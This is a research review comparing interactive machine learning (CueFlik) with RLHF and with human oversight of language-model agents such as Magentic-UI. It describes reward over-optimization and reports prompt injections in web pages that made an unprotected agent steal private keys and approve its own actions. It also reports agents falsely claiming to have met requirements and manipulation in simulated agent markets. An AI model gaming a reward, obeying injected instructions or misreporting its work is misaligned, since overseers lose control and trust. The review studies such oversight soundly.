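The most important difference is that CueFlik's users shape a model for their own use, while InstructGPT's contractors shaped one for strangers. The contractors had to guess what each prompt's writer wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they may have guessed wrong. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room, so their preferences also influenced the data. In a section titled "Who are we aligning to?", they say they aligned the model to this particular group of people, not to human values in general.

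Handing the judgment to someone else loses information. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an earlier OpenAI project in which people chose the best of four texts. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with their hired labelers only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. Chance agreement would have been 25%. A later team improved agreement through detailed instructions, regular feedback and direct communication with the labelers. A CueFlik user needs none of this, because the person with the goal also gives the labels.

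InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Most comparisons were judged by only one contractor each, to save money, so most of the data can't show where contractors would have disagreed. Revolt had several people judge the same item and used their disagreements to find ambiguous categories.

Kaufmann and colleagues also warn that people often construct their preferences while answering, so the order and wording of the questions can change the result. This resembles concept evolution, but they take the idea from psychology and recommender systems research.

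Feedback also comes much more slowly in RLHF. Lambert says a typical contract for preference data runs about six weeks, with a new batch each week and visible improvement in the model by the fourth or fifth. This is closer to the pace of the specialists' meetings with biochemists in *Power to the People* than to that of any system Amershi built.

RLHF does not mathematically require this arrangement. When Christiano and colleagues taught the robot to do backflips, they gave the feedback themselves, on a goal they had chosen, and finished within an hour, which was much more like interactive machine learning. RLHF moved further from interactive machine learning when companies used it to build a single assistant for a large public, and people who argue for personalized preferences are partly trying to bring the two closer again.

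### Decay and reward over-optimization

In CueFlik, people often kept adding labels after their model had reached its best point, and the model got worse. RLHF has a failure that looks similar, called reward over-optimization. The reward model only approximates what people want, so a system optimized too far for predicted reward will find outputs that the reward model overrates. The predicted reward keeps rising while the outputs get worse.

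Quality declines for different reasons in CueFlik and RLHF. CueFlik's images stay the same, and its model gets worse because some of the later examples represent the concept poorly. In RLHF, the system generates new outputs, and training favors those with the highest predicted reward, including those that score well only because the reward model overestimates them. The reward model can make these errors even if every human judgment was sound.

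More human input therefore has opposite effects in CueFlik and RLHF. A CueFlik user can keep the model from getting worse by labeling no more examples. In RLHF, over-optimization continues after raters stop, for as long as the system trains against the same reward model. New judgments may correct it, which is why Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training.

InstructGPT's penalty for moving away from the starting model is another defense, but it has limits. RLHF had made the model worse at some standard language tests, and strengthening the penalty lowered the model's reward without fully restoring performance on two of them. Mixing in text from the original training worked better.

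Poor judgments can cause trouble in RLHF too. InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because they had told the contractors to reward humility. If they were right, the problem was the contractors' preference, which the reward model may have learned correctly.

The reliability plot in Amershi's 2010 study is a better parallel to over-optimization in RLHF than decay is. Participants raised the plotted score without improving their models, so they were pursuing a flawed measure of quality. Amershi described the same habit among professionals in a 2018 podcast interview, Data Stories' *Human-Driven Machine Learning with Saleema Amershi*. She said that when their tools show them a single accuracy figure, they often change settings by trial and error "to make the summary statistic go up". In both examples a person does the optimizing. Knox and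 Stone's hill-driving agents came closer to the failure in RLHF, since they scored higher on a learned reward model as they got worse at the task.

### What Amershi and others have said about the connection

Amershi also said in the interview that she no longer liked the term "interactive machine learning". Some people used it for any system with a human in the loop, a much broader meaning than it had in her own early work. After working with professional model builders, she had concluded that nearly all machine learning is interactive to some degree. People collect the data, choose the settings and examine the errors, and "even in things like reinforcement learning, someone has to specify the reward function". She worried that a separate term let researchers believe only some systems need good interfaces.

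RLHF is interactive in this broad sense, but almost everything else is too, so the definition cannot show a special relationship. Her remark about reward functions concerns the need for a person to specify the goal, not learning a reward from comparisons.

In early 2023, University of Washington students discussing *Power to the People* asked whether RLHF is traditional, because developers collect human knowledge infrequently and in pieces, or interactive, because a model of the feedback takes the place of the user (slides in Krishna's *Discussion #2*). Both descriptions are accurate, but the feedback model lacks a user's ability to see a surprising output and realize they wanted something else, which mattered in Amershi's studies. The feedback model changes only when people provide new judgments.

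At Stanford, Diyi Yang's course on human-centered language processing assigned the 2014 article as optional reading that spring. The lecture notes, *Human-in-the-loop* (Zelikman, 2023), note that methods with a human in the loop have a long history before RLHF. Their examples include a 2004 document classifier that accepted feedback on individual words as well as whole documents. Both courses compare RLHF with Amershi's work, but neither claims that RLHF came from it.

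Researchers studying rating interfaces have recently returned to some of the same design problems. Ouyang and colleagues had called designing ways to give feedback "an interesting human-computer interaction problem" and suggested letting raters edit or criticize responses. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, argues that alignment researchers still treat the interface as an implementation detail, and compares six designs. One breaks two long responses into separate claims and draws links between corresponding claims.

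Another design shows raters a map of all the agent's behaviors, grouped by similarity, and lets them compare whole groups. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that it raised agents' final scores by 69% in six simulated robotics tasks. The map resembles the CueFlik overviews of 2009, which also showed people the range of cases a model had to handle. The paper does not cite Amershi, so there is no documented influence here either.

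Jessica Hullman (2024), a computer scientist, was less sure that RLHF needs help of this kind. In a post on a statistics blog, she wrote that machine learning researchers could probably work out how to design a comparison task or how much to ask of each rater. She expected psychophysics and decision science to be more useful for such questions than human-computer interaction. She thought human-computer interaction could contribute more by questioning the goal itself, much as a good statistician may tell a client to collect different data. The field starts from what particular groups of people need and does not assume that they share the same values.

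Evidence since then only partly supports her on the narrower questions. Lambert still describes interface design for preference data as more of an art than a science, and says researchers have hardly studied how small changes affect the answers. Machine learning researchers may be able to solve these problems alone, but they had not done so by early 2026. Her larger point fits the comparison with CueFlik well, because a better ranking screen would not have changed whose preferences InstructGPT learned.

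A commenter on the post replied that the user interface is only one of many places where an advanced AI system could fail. The commenter could not see how a better interface would help with a system that had developed a goal in conflict with human goals and could manipulate people to achieve it. They regarded this as mainly a technical problem for machine learning. Hullman answered that human-computer interaction covers much more than the final interface, but agreed that it would not solve many of the specific problems that machine learning researchers call alignment. The objection also applies to Amershi's studies, because their participants taught systems that could misunderstand them but had no means of deceiving them.

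## How does this work carry over to human oversight of language-model agents?

A language-model agent takes a goal in ordinary words, plans how to reach it, and acts through tools such as a web browser or a code editor. When someone corrects an agent partway through a task, the correction is added to the text the model reads before it chooses its next action. This usually does not change the model's weights, the numbers set in training, so the next task starts without the correction unless the system has stored it. In CueFlik, by contrast, a new label changed the model itself. CueFlik only sorted pictures, but an agent can spend money or send an email while its user is looking elsewhere, so human oversight (a person's ability to follow, check, correct or stop what an AI system does) matters more for agents.

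Amershi turned to finished products before language-model agents existed. In 2019, she and 12 co-authors published *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, 18 design rules for products that already contain a trained model. One rule is that designers should make it easy to edit, refine or recover when the system is wrong.

### Magentic-UI

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source interface that Microsoft Research built to study how people and agents work together. Amershi is the last of the paper's 20 authors and a research manager in the lab that produced it. In Magentic-UI, a lead agent writes a plan and assigns each step to another agent or to the user. The other agents browse the web, write code or handle files.

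Before the agent acts, the user sees its plan as a list of steps in plain English and can rewrite it. If the agent plans to look for a laptop charger on Amazon, the user can send it to the manufacturer's site instead. Thomaz and Breazeal's participants wanted to guide their baking agent in a similar way.

The user can also pause the agent, take over its browser, and then return control to it. CueFlik has no equivalent of this or of the approval of risky actions. Magentic-UI's developers marked each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, and scrolling never does. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a second language model determines whether approval is needed.

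Magentic-UI's lead agent has instructions to ask for help only after the other agents have failed. Mozannar and colleagues had no data on when an interruption is worthwhile, so they set this rule by trying out the system informally. Cakmak and Thomaz had found that people disliked a robot that constantly asked questions, and some of Magentic-UI's 12 testers had similar complaints. Six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, though others preferred too many requests to too few.

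After a task, the user can check the answer against the agent's actions and screenshots, or ask follow-up questions. The user can also have the system turn the whole session, including any corrections, into a saved plan for similar tasks. This saved plan is the closest match to CueFlik, whose users could apply a finished rule to later searches. The system notably lacks an undo feature. Four testers wanted to return to an earlier step, change it and continue from there, much as CueFlik's users could go back to an earlier model in 2010.

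These are only resemblances, since Mozannar and colleagues do not cite the CueFlik papers, *Power to the People* or the 2019 guidelines. They say they built on a 2024 paper Amershi co-wrote about communication between people and agents.

They also tested how much a user's help could improve the results. On 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web research and other tools, the agents alone answered 30.3% correctly. With help from a simulated user, a language model that had a human-written solution plan for each question, they answered 51.9% correctly. The agents asked for help in only 10% of the tasks. However, the simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, when the agents had none, so its guidance does not explain the whole gain. A simulated user also closely resembles the oracle of learning theory.

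### What real users missed

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar, Amershi and three colleagues (2026) tested whether people could find an agent's errors. They ran three studies of the trace, which is the record of plans, actions and reasons that an agent shows its user. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

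In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once. The tasks and many of the quotations match those in the Magentic-UI paper, so the two papers probably report the same sessions and are not independent evidence.

| Task | Attempts completed | Wrong results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
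| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

The aquarium errors were small, but they changed the answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, where residents pay less. Two participants noticed this and asked for resident prices, but the agent did not provide them.

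These figures measure the person and the agent together, so they do not show how often the person was at fault. But some participants clearly chose not to check. One saw that the agent was taking prices from an unofficial website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Participants rated the interface as easy to use, so confusing controls alone do not explain the errors. Many found the trace too long and repetitive, especially when they returned to a task after doing something else.

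### Three ways to shorten the trace

The second study compared three summaries of a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A "citation" version explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family buying museum passes would bring no guests.

Participants recognized the agent's wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. The specification took the longest, almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. Each summary was used for a different set of three tasks, so easier tasks could explain part of the difference. Eight of the 12 participants had also been in the first study and already knew the system.

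The participants' explanations are more informative than the percentages. Half of the participants accepted at least one wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely, since the steps can look sensible even when the agent carried one out badly. But people also felt lost when a summary left out the process.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore linked the specification to the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. An icon showed whether the agent had met the requirement, contradicted it or found too little information. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the old one. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

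The researchers reported the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that seconds and confidence ratings can go on the same scale:

g = J × (new average − old average) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the two groups combined, and J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 271 seconds on average with the old interface and 230 with the new one. With s about 62 seconds and J about 0.97, this gives 0.97 × (−41) / 62, or about −0.65. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For the rows below that cover all answers, the researchers used a related formula for paired data.

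| Measure | Old interface | New interface | g | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, errors found | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1–7), all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence (1–7), errors missed | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

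With so few participants, the confidence intervals are very wide. For the errors that people found, the data are consistent with anything from a large time saving to a slight loss. Only the interval for the rise in confidence when people missed an error excludes zero, and it barely does. Even these intervals may be too narrow, because the analysis treats judgments by the same person as independent.

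The accuracy figures slightly overstate the new interface's benefit. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The whole gain came from two correct answers that participants had rejected with the old interface. The new interface also seems to have made participants more confident in the wrong answers they missed.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed to this. The researchers had made the annotations by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a check mark even when the agent wrongly reported meeting it. As with CueFlik's reliability plot, people relied on a summary that contained no independent check.

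The experiment may also understate how much a better trace can help. Participants could use the web freely, and many simply did the task themselves, which would have reduced the difference between the interfaces. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

### When people's standards change

Some results were hard to score because participants changed their minds about what they wanted. In the first study, several people added dishes to their order after seeing the menu. One noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided this was "probably good enough". The three people who discovered that aquarium prices varied by day each wanted a different calculation, based on the average price, the highest price or weekend prices.

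In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) studied people who were building automatic checks for the output of language models. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria partly by grading, which the paper calls criteria drift. They therefore can't realistically write a complete list of requirements in advance, for the same reason that Simard and colleagues gave for labeling guidelines.

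Criteria drift closely resembles concept evolution, but it causes a different problem. A labeler can revise earlier labels, but when someone's standards change while an agent is working, the plan is out of date and the agent may already have acted on it. Magentic-UI often handled such changes badly. One participant complained that it "had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite Shankar and colleagues for criteria drift but not the 2014 study of concept evolution, although Amershi co-wrote it.

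Changing standards also weaken the argument that better agents will make checking unnecessary. An agent can do exactly what someone asked and still produce something they no longer want. It also has to fill in details they never mentioned. On the aquarium's website, where Washington residents have to tick a box, the agent consistently assumed the user was not a resident. On a children's museum's site, which listed every price on one page, it consistently assumed the user was one.

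### Is a human in the loop enough?

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that putting a person in the loop does not by itself create oversight. To intervene in time, the person needs to understand what the system can do, see what it is doing, and have real control over it. In the systems Passi and Singh observed, developers mostly provided ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval requests, and neglected to help people understand and observe the system. An approval request is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

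Their fieldwork in a computational biology lab shows why checking the answer may not be enough. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged the results. The fly it used happened to be close to the group average, so the answer passed the lab's automatic test, and the researchers discovered the mistake only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

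Reviewing the steps can be a lot of work, however. Passi and Singh take an example from *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), by Epperson, Bansal and colleagues, including Amershi. Five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A user who is responsible for reviewing all of that and misses something may be blamed for a failure they had little chance of preventing. Passi and Singh call people in this position "moral crumple zones", a term from Madeleine Clare Elish, and want the companies that build and deploy agents to share the responsibility.

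In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves operators out of practice for the rare moments when they have to take over. Someone who approves an agent's actions all day may stop reading them carefully and gradually lose the skill needed to judge them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite *Power to the People* as part of the machine learning tradition behind the phrase "human in the loop".

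Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor oversight could affect training. If developers treat a user's approval as a sign of success, a tired user who approves anything fluent will reward fluency. The next model may then produce more confident summaries and simpler plans, which are even easier to approve without thought. Approvals given during ordinary use would become training data, which would connect the correction of a single task to RLHF.

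Some parts of this argument have stronger evidence than others. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on doctors, essay writers and software developers, as well as blog posts by frustrated users. They present the training loop as a possibility but do not demonstrate it. The Microsoft studies cannot settle whether oversight erodes skill, because each session lasted only an hour.

The Microsoft researchers largely agree with the critics on the narrower question of whether current traces work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that listing and summarizing an agent's steps does not support effective checking and creates "an illusion of accountability". Their specification was an attempt to provide the understanding and observation that Passi and Singh found missing, but it did not help people catch more errors.

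Magentic-UI's stronger protections are those that do not depend on the user's attention. Its agents run in isolated containers with a separate browser that has none of the user's passwords. None of 24 simulated attacks and risky requests succeeded against the standard version. When the researchers switched off the protections, malicious instructions hidden in web pages could make the system steal private keys, or log in to its own interface and approve its own actions. But containers cannot detect errors such as a wrong aquarium price, and visible safeguards may make people less watchful. One tester felt confident leaving several tasks to run unattended because "a lot of safeguards have been implemented".

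Mitchell and colleagues propose measures that also work when the overseer is tired. An organization can plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, move people between tasks, and make sure reviewers do not benefit from approving the work. It can also have people record their own judgment before they see the agent's recommendation. None of the three Microsoft studies tested these measures, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recommend research on similar ways to make users think before they accept an answer.

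Oversight could be harder still in a market where a buyer's agent bargains with other agents, whose plans and reasons the buyer may not be able to see. In a collection of forecasts for 2026 by Microsoft Research, Amershi described a coming economy in which agents "collaborate, negotiate, and transact on behalf of people and organizations". Her group had built a simulated market, Magentic Marketplace, to study this, and early experiments showed systematic biases, manipulation and failures of coordination. She said the group would work on "oversight mechanisms" over the coming year, but did not describe them.
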